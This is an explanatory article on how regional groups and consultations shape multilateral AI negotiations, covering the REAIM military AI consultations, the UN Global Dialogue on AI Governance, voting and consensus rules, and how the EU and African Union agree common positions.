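# Regional consultations and common positions in multilateral AI negotiations

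## Groups, meetings and decision rules

Regional coordination in AI diplomacy is the work that states of one region do together before a wider international meeting on AI. Outsiders easily confuse its two main forms, regional consultations and common positions. In a regional consultation, a host government or a UN body gathers the states of a region, collects their views and writes its own account of them. A common position is a text that the members of a group have themselves agreed and that someone presents in the group's name.

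Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations on military AI during 2025, ahead of a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. They met officials in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports on all five. It often uses phrases such as "a number of participants" and "many states", and Afina takes sole responsibility for the views expressed. The governments that sent officials to the consultations have not agreed to anything in the report.

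On 6 September 2023, after a two-day conference in Port of Spain, members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets from sensor data without human intervention. According to CARICOM's announcement, they called for the "urgent pursuit of an international legally binding instrument". They also raised a regional concern that such weapons might end up with armed groups and terrorists. Because the governments issued the declaration themselves, their diplomats can quote it in New York, and other delegations can hold them to it.

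A consultation can grow into a common position. *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean states*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, describes one such case. A two-day conference in Costa Rica in February 2023 followed a series of diplomatic consultations in New York and Geneva, and ended with 33 states agreeing to the Belén Communiqué. When it is unclear whether a text is a consultation report or a common position, it helps to ask who could have changed its wording. The convener or the convener's drafter can change a consultation report, while changing a common position requires the members to act together.

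### The groups

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups, mainly to share out seats on its bodies. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists 54 members in the African Group, 55 in the Asia-Pacific Group, 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean Group, 23 in the Eastern European Group and 28 in the Western European and Others Group. The "others" include Australia, Canada, Israel and New Zealand. Türkiye takes part in both the Asia-Pacific and the Western group. The United States formally belongs to no group but attends the Western group as an observer.

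The UN's regional groups are of limited use for negotiating. They exist formally for elections and ceremonies, according to *Groups of Member States*, a UN guide for delegates, although some also coordinate on substance or share information. Their chairs change every month, which makes it hard to steer a long negotiation. Conveners of consultations also do not have to follow the UN's groupings. For the 2025 military AI meetings, they put Canada and the United States with Europe, placed Mexico with Latin America, and treated West Asia and the Middle East as a separate region.

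Regional organisations are more firmly established, with founding treaties, permanent staff and their own procedures for adopting a text. The European Union, with 27 members, runs a diplomatic service and coordinates on all UN business, even though its members sit in three UN groups: France in the Western one, Estonia in the Eastern European one and Cyprus in the Asia-Pacific one. The African Union has 55 members and an office in New York, but the African Group usually speaks in the General Assembly, and the Union's office lends it meeting rooms. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in 2025, and CARICOM has fifteen.

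Some coalitions cut across regions. Developing countries formed the G77 and China, their main coalition at the UN, to increase their joint negotiating capacity. It has around 130 members and coordinates on everything in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. On disarmament, the larger caucus is the Non-Aligned Movement, some 120 states that do not consider themselves formally aligned with or against any major power bloc. AI comes up in both settings, so a developing country may negotiate alongside the G77 on access to computing power and alongside the Non-Aligned Movement on weapons. BRICS operates outside these UN structures, chiefly through its leaders' joint declarations. Brazil, Russia, India and China began it, South Africa joined in 2010, and newer members include Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates.

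A state can belong to several groups at once. Jamaica is a member of the UN's Latin American and Caribbean Group, CARICOM, the G77, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Alliance of Small Island States. In October 2023 its ambassador, Wallace (2023), in *First Committee General Debate*, delivered a group statement, a speech that one state gives for many, on disarmament for the 14 CARICOM members that have a UN seat. (The fifteenth, Montserrat, is a British territory.) By then Jamaica supported two regional texts on autonomous weapons from the same year, the Belén Communiqué with 32 other states and the Port of Spain declaration with its Caribbean neighbours. These two texts take similar positions, but when a state's groups disagree, its diplomats have to choose which text to defend, and a negotiator on the other side will probably have read both.

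### The meetings

Countries mostly discuss civilian and military AI in separate forums. Civilian discussions start from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation in which UN members committed to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue by resolution in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, after what the United Nations (2026) described as six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the divides between countries, safety and human rights. The Dialogue is open to all UN members, as well as to companies, academics and campaigners. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. A second session will coincide with the high-level review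 of the Compact in New York in May 2027.

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, meets each autumn and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly. Autonomous weapons are now a regular item there, and 163 states supported the October 2026 resolution on them (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

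In a separate forum in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The treaty restricts particular kinds of arms and has 128 parties.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in The Hague in 2023, and later summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. It covers military AI in general, from logistics software to targeting, and includes companies and researchers as well as officials. *Pathways to Action* (2026), the document of the third summit, describes this "multistakeholder character" as the series' distinct added value. But Afina reports that many participants in the 2025 consultations told the conveners they would rather deliberate with other states inside the UN.

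### How a meeting ends

What a united group can achieve depends at least as much on how a meeting reaches its result as on the group's size. Four ways of reaching a result recur in AI diplomacy.

Under consensus, a text passes if no state formally objects. The CCW works this way, so any single country can block an agreement, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives this as the reason to expect a low common denominator there. The parties ended their November 2026 conference by agreeing to two more years of discussion, without committing to binding rules. Uniting gives a group no additional veto, since each member already has one, but it makes an objection easier to sustain. A small state that objects alone will come under pressure from every side, often in its own capital, whereas thirty states with the same objection are hard to isolate and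 have to be offered something. Unity helps much less when a group wants a text to pass, because one firm objection can block it even if a hundred states are in favour.

Consensus is a weaker requirement in the General Assembly than in the CCW, because delegations in the Assembly can always call a vote if consensus fails. This gives objectors there a reason to settle that objectors in the CCW don't have.

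In a recorded vote, each state's choice is made public and a text passes if more states vote yes than no, with abstentions not counted. A bloc's influence here comes from the number of votes it has. The clearest recent example on AI is the Second Committee's vote of 25 November 2026, which approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in convening countries on non-military AI for development. If eleven states had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the draft would have failed. CARICOM alone has 14 votes, so even a small caucus can decide a vote that close if its members vote together.

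Members of a group often do not vote together. Paraguay voted against the Russian draft and Zambia abstained, although both belong to the G77, which coordinates on every subject in the committee where the vote took place. The objectors were better coordinated. Ireland spoke for the European Union, and Canada spoke for itself, Australia and New Zealand, so two speakers represented thirty states.

Winning a vote also does not ensure that states will follow the text. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the British delegate's remark that the result showed a lack of consensus has some force. The United States was among the draft's critics. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a background paper for a dialogue on AI cooperation, cites the UN's scientific panel on AI as putting the American share of computing power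 in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75%. A majority of states can put a principle on record despite US opposition, but it has little influence over how those supercomputers are used.

REAIM summits end with a document that the hosts finalize and each government chooses whether to endorse. A government that disagrees can decline to endorse the text but cannot block it. Regional groups have leverage because hosts want many endorsers from every part of the world. A region that says early which sentence would keep it from signing therefore has a fair chance of getting that sentence changed. The conveners of the 2025 consultations clearly understood this, since they asked governments why they had endorsed the earlier summits' documents or what procedural or substantive obstacles had prevented them from doing so.

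The drawback of an opt-in text is that drafters are tempted to use language that few states will refuse. In the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Blueprint for Action from Seoul, endorsing states "commit to engaging in further discussions" and encourage the development of legal reviews and confidence-building measures. States that find such language too weak or too strong can write their own. The Belén Communiqué was the third joint statement on its subject within weeks. The United States had proposed one of the earlier two, a political declaration. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, describes the communiqué as significantly stronger than the other statements.

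The Global Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary in which its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, set down what they had heard. The summary, published by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET) in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the persistent divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. No group could have vetoed a line or insisted on one, but a group can make the same point through many speakers in nearly the same words, until the chairs would have trouble leaving it out. Any benefit would come later, when someone drafting a resolution cites the summary as a sign of where states were heading. An opponent can always correctly reply that no state agreed to it.

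### Why states coordinate, and what it costs them

The most common reason states work through groups is a shortage of people. Between 6 and 10 July 2026, Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue, the UN telecommunication agency's AI for Good summit and the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society. A mission with two or three diplomats cannot follow all three events. Members of a group can divide up the meetings and share notes, and one speaker can read a statement for all of them. Money is part of the same problem. Zambia said it abstained in November because funds had not been secured for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

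Governments and their advisers most readily justify regional common positions as a way to gain bargaining weight. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* argues that without a shared baseline, African states will go on negotiating one by one with the dominant regulatory blocs. The think tank therefore wants their delegations to arrive with a coordinated position built on the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. Reginald Armour, attorney general of Trinidad and Tobago, told the Port of Spain conference that taking a collective position on disarmament treaties was a long-standing Caribbean tradition, as Jamaica Observer (2023) reported. How much weight coordination adds is hard to measure, and it will differ between a forum that votes, where fourteen states have fourteen votes, and one that decides by consensus, where votes are not counted.

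States also pool expertise in groups, so the difficult analysis has to be done only once. In the 2025 consultations, many participants named limited capacity in staff, money and technology as a risk in its own right. Few foreign ministries could have spared the lawyers to write alone what the African Union produced as a group, a single position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG* records that the position has eleven sections, covering matters such as sovereignty and due diligence, and that the African Union sent it to the UN working group on the subject.

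However, a text that every member can accept may say very little. Afina found that states rank the risks of AI differently within regions as well as between them, and that they have different ideas of what armed forces are for, since in parts of Latin America soldiers mainly build infrastructure and respond to disasters. Drafters who have to satisfy every member will tend to choose wording that avoids these differences. In the Belén and Port of Spain texts, though, members said plainly that they wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, presumably because they were close to agreement before they met.

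Agreeing on a common position also takes time. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), dated 16 April, ministers stressed the need for "coordinated positions" in global forums. They also asked the Union's Commission to speed up work on the Common African Position on AI, which was still unfinished less than three months before the Global Dialogue opened.

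## How to plan and run a regional consultation

A regional consultation binds no one, so a government can organise one within a few months without waiting for its neighbours to agree on anything. The organisers' choices still determine whose views reach the main meeting and whether those views arrive early enough to change it. Two rounds of consultations on military AI, one before each of the last two REAIM summits, illustrate these choices. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR attended all ten meetings and wrote up both rounds. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* covers the five meetings of 2024, and a later report covers the five of 2025. The last column of the table shows the number of weeks between the end of each consultation and the opening of the summit.

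| Consultation | Region | Co-host from the region | Weeks before summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 27 February 2024 | Asia | Singapore | 28 |
| Istanbul, 23 May 2024 | South East Europe, Middle East, South Caucasus, Central Asia | Türkiye | 16 |
| Online, 30 May 2024 | Europe and North America | none | 15 |
| Nairobi, 6 June 2024 | Africa | Kenya | 14 |
| Santiago, 14 June 2024 | Latin America and the Caribbean | Chile, Costa Rica | 12 |
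| Seoul, 20–21 May 2025 | Asia-Pacific | South Korea | 37 |
| Geneva and online, 5 June 2025 | Europe and North America | France | 35 |
| Islamabad, 17–18 June 2025 | West Asia and the Middle East | Pakistan | 33 |
| Nairobi, 27–28 August 2025 | Africa | Kenya | 23 |
| New York and online, 8–9 December 2025 | Latin America and the Caribbean | none | 8 |

### Who convenes and who pays

In both rounds, the governments behind the summits convened the consultations and looked for partners in the regions. The Netherlands and South Korea did so in 2024, and Spain joined them in 2025 as host of the next summit. Most of the 2024 co-hosts brought in an institution of their own, such as the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, Türkiye's defence university or the law faculty of the University of Chile. A local partner is likely to know which officials and academics to invite.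 Officials in Kampala may also see an invitation from Nairobi differently than one from The Hague.

In 2025 UNIDIR served as "knowledge partner", which meant that its staff facilitated the discussions, led the sessions with outside experts and wrote the report. South Korea and Spain paid for that study, and the UNIDIR programme that carried it out also has support from seven other European governments and Microsoft. Several participants told the conveners that REAIM seemed Western-led, and some worried about double standards. The list of funders makes that impression harder to dispel, although it does not show that anyone steered the discussion.

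The simplest thing a convener can do about this is to share the role of host with a government from the region. Chile and Costa Rica co-hosted the Latin American and Caribbean meeting in 2024. A year later, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands hosted it in New York, making it the only consultation of that round without a co-host from its own region. This was unfortunate because several of the region's governments had objected to the substance of the 2024 summit text.

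### How to draw the region

The regional group a convener puts a state in can affect how its views are later reported. Afina, for example, reports opinions mostly by region. In 2025, Mexico joined the Latin American meeting, while Canada and the United States joined the European one. Afina doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably political. Canada and the United States are NATO allies of most European states. Mexico belongs to the UN's Latin American and Caribbean Group and shares that region's long record of campaigning against nuclear weapons. If the conveners had gone by geography and put Mexico with Canada and the United States, its views on nuclear questions would probably have appeared as a minority opinion in a summary of mostly NATO members' views.

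Regions can also change between rounds. The 2024 Istanbul meeting covered South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia, which span two of the UN's groups. In 2025 the conveners instead held a meeting in Islamabad for West Asia and the Middle East. Anyone who compares the two reports to see how opinion in the Middle East has changed is therefore comparing different sets of states.

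The conveners also adapted the subject to the region. In both years the Latin American and Caribbean consultation went beyond the armed forces to cover law enforcement, border security and the fight against transnational organised crime. Afina attributes this to the region's "security landscape and realities". Participants in 2025 pointed out that their states do not fight one another. A discussion of battlefield AI alone would have missed many of the uses that these governments have to regulate, such as the decision-support software for police officers that featured in the 2024 exercises. However, the region's answers are harder to compare with those of other regions because its officials discussed a broader subject.

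### Whom to invite

The convener of a meeting on military AI needs officials from both the foreign and the defence ministry. REAIM's conveners left the choice of delegates to the invited governments, and many participants felt the defence sector had been missing from the conversation in recent years. They disagreed about how to fix this. A few states thought some topics were too sensitive for anyone except defence officials, while a number of others wanted to keep a forum where different parts of government learn from one another.

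Some governments have no ministry with clear responsibility for military AI. Afina reports that in others, separate invitations to different ministries caused friction between them. Organisers would avoid much of this by sending one letter to the foreign ministry, copying the defence ministry, and requesting an official from each.

A few states also asked how the hosts decide which countries belong to each consultation and which are invited to the summit. Participants noticed that certain states were absent, though Afina does not name them. Publishing the criteria and the list of invited states would take almost no effort, but it would reveal any decision to leave a government out, which a convener may have diplomatic reasons not to disclose.

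Regional consultations can also include people who don't represent states. In 2024, researchers and officials of international bodies attended alongside the states, including some from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Organization of Turkic States and the UN's disarmament office. In 2025, the conveners set aside more time for companies, academics and campaigners. After the consultations in Seoul, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, UNIDIR led a one-day round table for these groups, which state officials could also attend. The one-day Geneva meeting had open segments instead.

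Keeping the two kinds of discussion apart, at least in the report, is useful because governments and outsiders often want different things. Before the Global Dialogue, the UN collected written submissions from both. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to a UN announcement published by IT-Online. A report that blended the two could easily credit a region's governments with priorities they do not hold.

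### What to ask

The 2024 organisers assumed that many officials would be new to the subject. Before each of the four meetings held in person, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, led a day of forecasting exercises. Participants worked through concrete situations, such as buying an AI surveillance system from abroad or taking military decisions under tension and time pressure. The next day the officials turned to six broad questions:

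- What are the region's most important challenges in using military AI responsibly?
- What helps or hinders regional and international cooperation?
- How does the region see the application of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and what makes it difficult to apply?
- How do states put responsible AI into practice, and what good practices can they share?
- What should international discussions give priority to?
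- What should be the next steps in governance?

All five meetings in 2025 followed the same three-part agenda, with small changes for local circumstances. Officials first described their national priorities, any strategies they had written, and whether and how their armed forces were using AI. They then looked back at REAIM and at their own decisions on its earlier documents. Finally, they discussed what the next summit should cover and how REAIM should relate to the UN's work. UNIDIR added a tabletop exercise with a fictional scenario because the 2024 consultations had recommended one.

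With a shared agenda, if African officials stress one danger and West Asian officials another, the difference is less likely to come from the questions. Of the three parts, the look back was probably the most useful to the hosts, because it identified particular changes. General questions about the future produce much longer lists. Afina sets out the participants' main recommendations for action in 22 entries under seven headings, with no order of priority. No summit host could act on all of them, and a convener would learn more by also asking each delegation which change it cares about most.

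### Attribution and the written report

A convener should decide before the meeting whether the report will name the state behind each remark, because this affects what officials are willing to say. Afina's account of the 2025 round mostly gives opinions by region rather than by government. This probably helped to draw out some of its most useful material, such as a dispute between ministries over an invitation, which few governments would have wanted published under their own name.

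A reader cannot tell whether "a number of states" means four or fourteen. Even the votes from the tabletop exercise appear only as percentages of each region's total, which do not show how many people took part.

Remarks for the public record have the opposite weakness, since they can promote a government's work without explaining what it wants from the negotiations. At the Arab consultation on the Global Dialogue in May 2026, Faten Al-Anzi, speaking for the Saudi data and AI authority, described the kingdom's AI ethics principles, data protection law, at least 300 data offices in government bodies and at least 170 AI representatives, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The reported remarks revealed little about what Saudi Arabia wanted from the UN meeting.

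Conveners can encourage candour and still create a partial public record by keeping the discussion unattributed and inviting governments to submit written statements for publication. The UN published the written submissions for the Global Dialogue.

REAIM used one writer for all ten meetings, which made it easier to compare regions and years but also meant that one person's judgement shaped the whole record. Afina's report combines participants' views with UNIDIR's own observations, and readers have to watch for the difference. Sending participants a draft of their region's chapter would catch misunderstandings, provided the convener asks for factual corrections and does not let the review turn into a negotiation.

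### When to hold it

The Latin American and Caribbean consultation ended on 9 December 2025, eight weeks before the A Coruña summit opened on 4 February. The three governments that hosted it also ran the summit series, so they could take a good suggestion straight to the drafters of the summit document. Participants in the consultations had asked to see the first draft as early as possible and to have ample time for approval at home, which can involve several ministries and levels of clearance. If a government needs even four weeks for this, the drafters had only four weeks left, including Christmas and New Year. That is enough time to add a paragraph or change a sentence that would keep a state from signing, but hardly enough to rethink the document's structure and consult the other regions again.

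The written report came too late to help much. It is dated 2026 and refers to the summit as upcoming, so UNIDIR presumably finished it in January or the first days of February.

Latin America and the Caribbean was also the last region consulted in 2024, although twelve weeks remained after the Santiago consultation. A different region could go last each time.

Meeting very early causes a different problem. Officials met in Seoul in May 2025, more than eight months before the summit and before the General Assembly's First Committee took up military AI again that autumn. They could influence the choice of themes but probably had no text to react to. The obvious solution is to consult twice, with a full meeting early on and a short online session once a draft exists. In 2024 a few states joined online consultations on the draft Seoul document and appreciated them. A few others told the conveners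 that they had first seen the text at the summit.

### The UN regional commissions in 2026

Preparations for the Global Dialogue worked differently, because the UN already has an economic and social commission in each of five regions, with its own staff and member states. The Dialogue's co-chairs circulated a roadmap for informal consultations on 28 February 2026, according to their letter, quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *United Nations Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Three of the commissions then held regional meetings, which are listed in *The 2nd Interregional Dialogue on Digital Cooperation* (2026), a concept note from ESCWA, the commission for Western Asia.

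The commission for Africa, ECA, held the first meeting, in Addis Ababa on 27 April. ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026) describes a meeting of policymakers, international organisations, academics, companies, civil society and young people, within a larger African forum on science and technology. The meeting's organisers wanted to share good practices, discuss human rights and digital sovereignty, address capacity gaps and promote open-source AI. They also wanted to make rules more compatible across regions and to send "concrete policy messages" to Geneva. Both co-chairs of the Global Dialogue spoke by video link. ECA lists the Dialogue's draft themes and structure among the meeting's documents, which suggests participants had something specific to comment on.

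The meeting produced a consultation report and the Addis Ababa Declaration on AI governance. The declaration's standing is easy to overrate, because only one of the twelve panellists was an official of an African government (Egypt). The others included a Nigerian professor and representatives of a German aid agency, a Tunisian company and the West African Development Bank. Officials from Sierra Leone, South Africa and the Central African Republic spoke in other parts of the programme, and more governments may have attended without speaking.

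An African diplomat can cite the declaration as a sign of what people in the region wanted, but it does not carry the weight of a position that the African Union's members have agreed. Their Common African Position on AI was still unfinished that month. The declaration's name may also cause confusion. ECA's *African stakeholders adopt Addis Ababa Declaration calling for transformative action* (2026) is about a different declaration, on sustainable development, which came from a forum in the same city three days later.

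The commission for Western Asia, ESCWA, held the Arab consultation in Cairo on 19 May with the League of Arab States, and Egypt's communications ministry hosted it. The Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2026) reported that the consultation coincided with the founding meetings of an Arab committee on AI and emerging technologies. This pairing was sensible because delegates had to make only one trip, and a new committee of Arab states could in principle turn some of what it heard into a common position.

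The Latin American and Caribbean commission, ECLAC, held an online consultation on 26 May in coordination with Costa Rica and the UN's office for digital technologies. In a presentation on Costa Rica's AI policy, Salazar and Bogantes call the event an "articulated voice" towards the UN Dialogue. Organisers tend to describe their own events this way, but an online consultation does not by itself give a region a common position.

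ESCWA's note lists no consultation on the Dialogue by the Asia-Pacific commission (ESCAP) or the European commission. Representatives of the two commissions appear in the note's programme only to discuss a separate UN process on the information society. ESCAP held a meeting in Bangkok on 22 April, but its *Policy Dialogue on Advancing Cross regional Collaboration on Digital Innovation* (2026) describes a 75-minute, invitation-only side event on digital innovation in general. The lack of a consultation matters less for Europe, where the EU coordinates its members, than for Asia, which has no equivalent body for the whole region. Asian views reached the co-chairs in writing, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the largest group of written submissions came from civil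 society, and these cannot replace a meeting of governments.

The dates were also awkward. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue gives 30 April as the deadline for written submissions, which informed the agenda. The African meeting took place three days before that, and the Arab and Latin American meetings came weeks after it, too late to help anyone prepare a submission. Their results could still inform speeches in July, and because the Dialogue negotiated no text, a late meeting did less harm than it would have before a summit with a document to sign. ESCWA scheduled ten minutes in total for the three commissions to compare their results on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, so the comparison could only help to prepare the 2027 session.

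A shortage of money probably explains some of this. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, which left it dependent on voluntary contributions and existing staff. An organiser in that position has reason to attach a consultation to another event or hold it online.

### Visas, language and a permanent process

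An invitation is of little use to an official who cannot travel or follow the debate. Participants in the 2025 REAIM round mentioned trouble with visas for the summits and difficulty working only in English. Online access removes the visa problem, and meeting in New York mostly does too, because nearly every government already has diplomats there. Those diplomats will then make up most of the attendees, so a convener who wants more defence officials may have to bring them from their capitals. For the Global Dialogue, the United Nations supported selected participants from developing countries with help from the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

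Participants proposed multilingual glossaries of key terms. These would help people who draft or translate a text, but an official who struggles to follow a live discussion in English needs an interpreter, which costs more.

Afina records that participants also suggested inviting regional organisations to the consultations and summits, finding "regional champions" to make sure local circumstances are considered, and arranging talks between armed forces. They wanted a single contact point for REAIM and a reliable way to pass on knowledge, because the officials responsible for the subject change jobs and their successors start again from nothing. For the Global Dialogue, Camelli and de Mooij proposed explicit targets for balanced participation. Such targets would also partly address the complaint about REAIM's invitations, because outsiders could compare attendance with a stated aim.

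The most ambitious proposal is to make the regional consultations permanent. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) suggests exploring this and argues that the 2024 round gave smaller and poorer countries a voice and a chance to work out their own positions. It adds that many governments may find it easier to pay for work in their own region than for a global body over which they have less influence. RSIS helped run the Singapore meeting, so it is not a neutral judge, but later attendance gives its view some support. Many governments that declined to endorse the 2024 summit document kept coming to the consultations, which suggests they found them worthwhile for their own sake.

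A standing process would make it easier to keep records, fix dates well ahead and rotate the order of the regions. The main obstacle is disagreement over which institution should host it, since many governments would rather deliberate inside the UN. Handing the consultations to the UN's regional commissions would meet this objection, but those commissions work on economic and social questions and have few ties to defence ministries, whose officials were already hard to attract to the REAIM meetings.

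## How a regional group agrees a common position

The members of a group usually agree a common position in five steps. Someone writes a first draft, experts from the member states revise it, each government clears it at home, ministers or ambassadors adopt it, and the group decides who may speak or negotiate on its behalf. Groups with weak institutions often skip the last step.

The European Union went through the whole sequence in 2022 as it prepared to negotiate a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, and many of the EU's working papers are public. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including all EU members, but is separate from the EU.

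### From first draft to mandate

The state or official who writes the draft, known as the penholder, strongly influences the result because everyone else has to argue for changes. The EU's penholder was its executive, the European Commission. On 18 August 2022 it put forward a draft decision that would allow it to negotiate the treaty, with directives on what it should try to achieve.

Groups with fewer staff often need outside help with drafting. UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the regional development bank CAF gave technical and financial support to the process that produced the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). When ministers approved the roadmap in the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), they also praised UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI and CAF's guide to writing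 AI policy. Both may well be useful, but organizations that support a process like this are well placed to get their own products into the resulting texts.

Next, experts look for the points on which governments disagree. Officials from the EU's 27 members discussed the Commission's draft on 8 and 13 September 2022 and sent in written comments. The Czech officials chairing the talks then tried to combine the comments but could not do so on national security. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) therefore contains two complete versions. Under Option A, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Option B omits that sentence and instructs the negotiator to keep national security out of the treaty, because the EU's own proposed AI Act did not cover it. Offering two finished texts was a good approach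 because each government had to choose something workable instead of only listing its objections.

Between meetings, delegates send each version to their capitals, where the relevant ministries decide what they can accept. The EU's governments had six days to consider the two options before the next meeting, and two more weeks before the final one. They can work this fast because every member keeps specialised diplomats in Brussels. A government with one official for all digital questions would struggle to reply in time.

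Some groups shorten this stage with a silence procedure. The penholder circulates a draft with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed unless a state objects before then. This saves a meeting, but a government's silence can mean either that it agrees or that it hasn't read the draft.

By the time ministers adopt a text, officials have normally finished it. In a note of 11 November, *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), staff of the Council of the European Union invited the members' ambassadors to confirm the agreed draft and pass it to ministers as an "A" item, which ministers approve without discussion. Ministers approved it on 21 November, about three months after the Commission's first draft. Zdeněk Nekula, the Czech agriculture minister, could sign it because any meeting of EU ministers can approve an "A" item. Similarly, the Latin American roadmap is dated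 2 October 2024, the day before the ministers' summit opened. The rank of the people who adopt a text is a guide to its authority but a poor guide to how closely they examined it.

Finally, the group has to decide who presents the text, whether that person may accept changes, and whom they must consult first. A speaker without authority to accept changes can only read the text out, so if another delegation offers a compromise during negotiations, the members have to meet again before anyone can answer.

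### The European Union

To act as a group, the EU can either give a negotiator a legal mandate or have its members coordinate a statement.

In *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), ministers in the Council of the European Union gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate the AI treaty on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, meaning those on which only the Union may act. The Commission had proposed a mandate without that limit, in a draft reproduced in EU Monitor's *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022).

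The decision places most of the duties on the Commission. It must negotiate on the basis of the directives, which ministers can revise, and it must consult a working party of national officials and report to it regularly. Member states' main duty comes from the principle of sincere cooperation in the EU's founding treaties, under which they and the EU's institutions help each other carry out their tasks. Ministers applied this principle by writing that member states at the talks should support the EU's negotiator "in full mutual respect". Where a subject falls partly under national powers, member states and the Commission must also cooperate closely so that the EU presents a united position. Each member state could still attend the talks and later sign the treaty in its own right.

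The adopted decision contains Option A's sentence on national security, so the governments that wanted to keep control of the subject got their wording, at least in the part of the mandate that ministers published. The finished treaty does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, which is close to what supporters of Option B had wanted.

Such a mandate can lead to binding law. The European Parliament consented to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Ministers gave final approval in April 2026 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), three and a half years after the mandate.

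The EU takes days or weeks to agree a coordinated statement at the UN. Diplomats from its 27 members meet in New York or Geneva and work on a text until nobody objects, and one of them or an EU official then reads it out. The EU's founding treaties oblige members to coordinate in international organisations and to uphold the Union's positions there, so a government that has agreed to a statement should not contradict it in its own speech. But it keeps its seat, its right to speak and its vote, and the EU itself has no vote in the General Assembly.

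The duty to cooperate can have legal force. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Sweden for proposing on its own to add a chemical to an international treaty's list of banned substances while the EU was still working out a common approach. However, the court has almost no jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, so a member that departed from the common position on military AI would annoy other members but probably could not be taken to court.

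The EU's representative can concede more to other delegations when working from a negotiating mandate than when reading an agreed statement. A mandate allows the negotiator to trade one point for another within the directives, whereas changing the wording of an agreed statement usually requires going back to 27 governments.

### The African Union

African governments adopted a continental strategy on AI and a set of demands on AI and security before they finished their Common African Position.

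The African Union Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the work on the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). UNESCO gave technical support, and other contributors included African Union bodies, five regional economic communities, the African Development Bank and experts from member states. The African Union's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024.

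The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is less useful to someone negotiating a UN text, because most of its fifteen areas of action concern domestic policy. Member states are to write national AI strategies, train and keep specialists, support start-ups and develop rules for the safety of advanced systems. The fourteenth area is greater African participation in global AI governance. A delegate can use the strategy to describe what Africa needs, but will find little guidance in it on which draft wording to accept or refuse.

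In the communiqué that the African Union Peace and Security Council adopted at its 1339th meeting, on 16 April 2026, ministers wanted Africa to control its own AI technology and to have AI systems in African languages. They favoured industrial policies that support keeping data in African countries, transferring technology and disclosing source code. They asked the Union's Commission to speed up work on an African AI fund and to look into a centre of excellence. They also wanted help closing the gaps in electricity, computing power, data and expertise. On military use, they wanted AI rules in line with the laws of war and "meaningful human control".

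Foreign companies are more likely to resist the demand on source code than any other, since the code is often among their most valuable property. An African negotiator could use it as an opening bid and settle for technology transfer or training. But the communiqué does not rank its demands, so the negotiator would have to guess which ones ministers are willing to trade.

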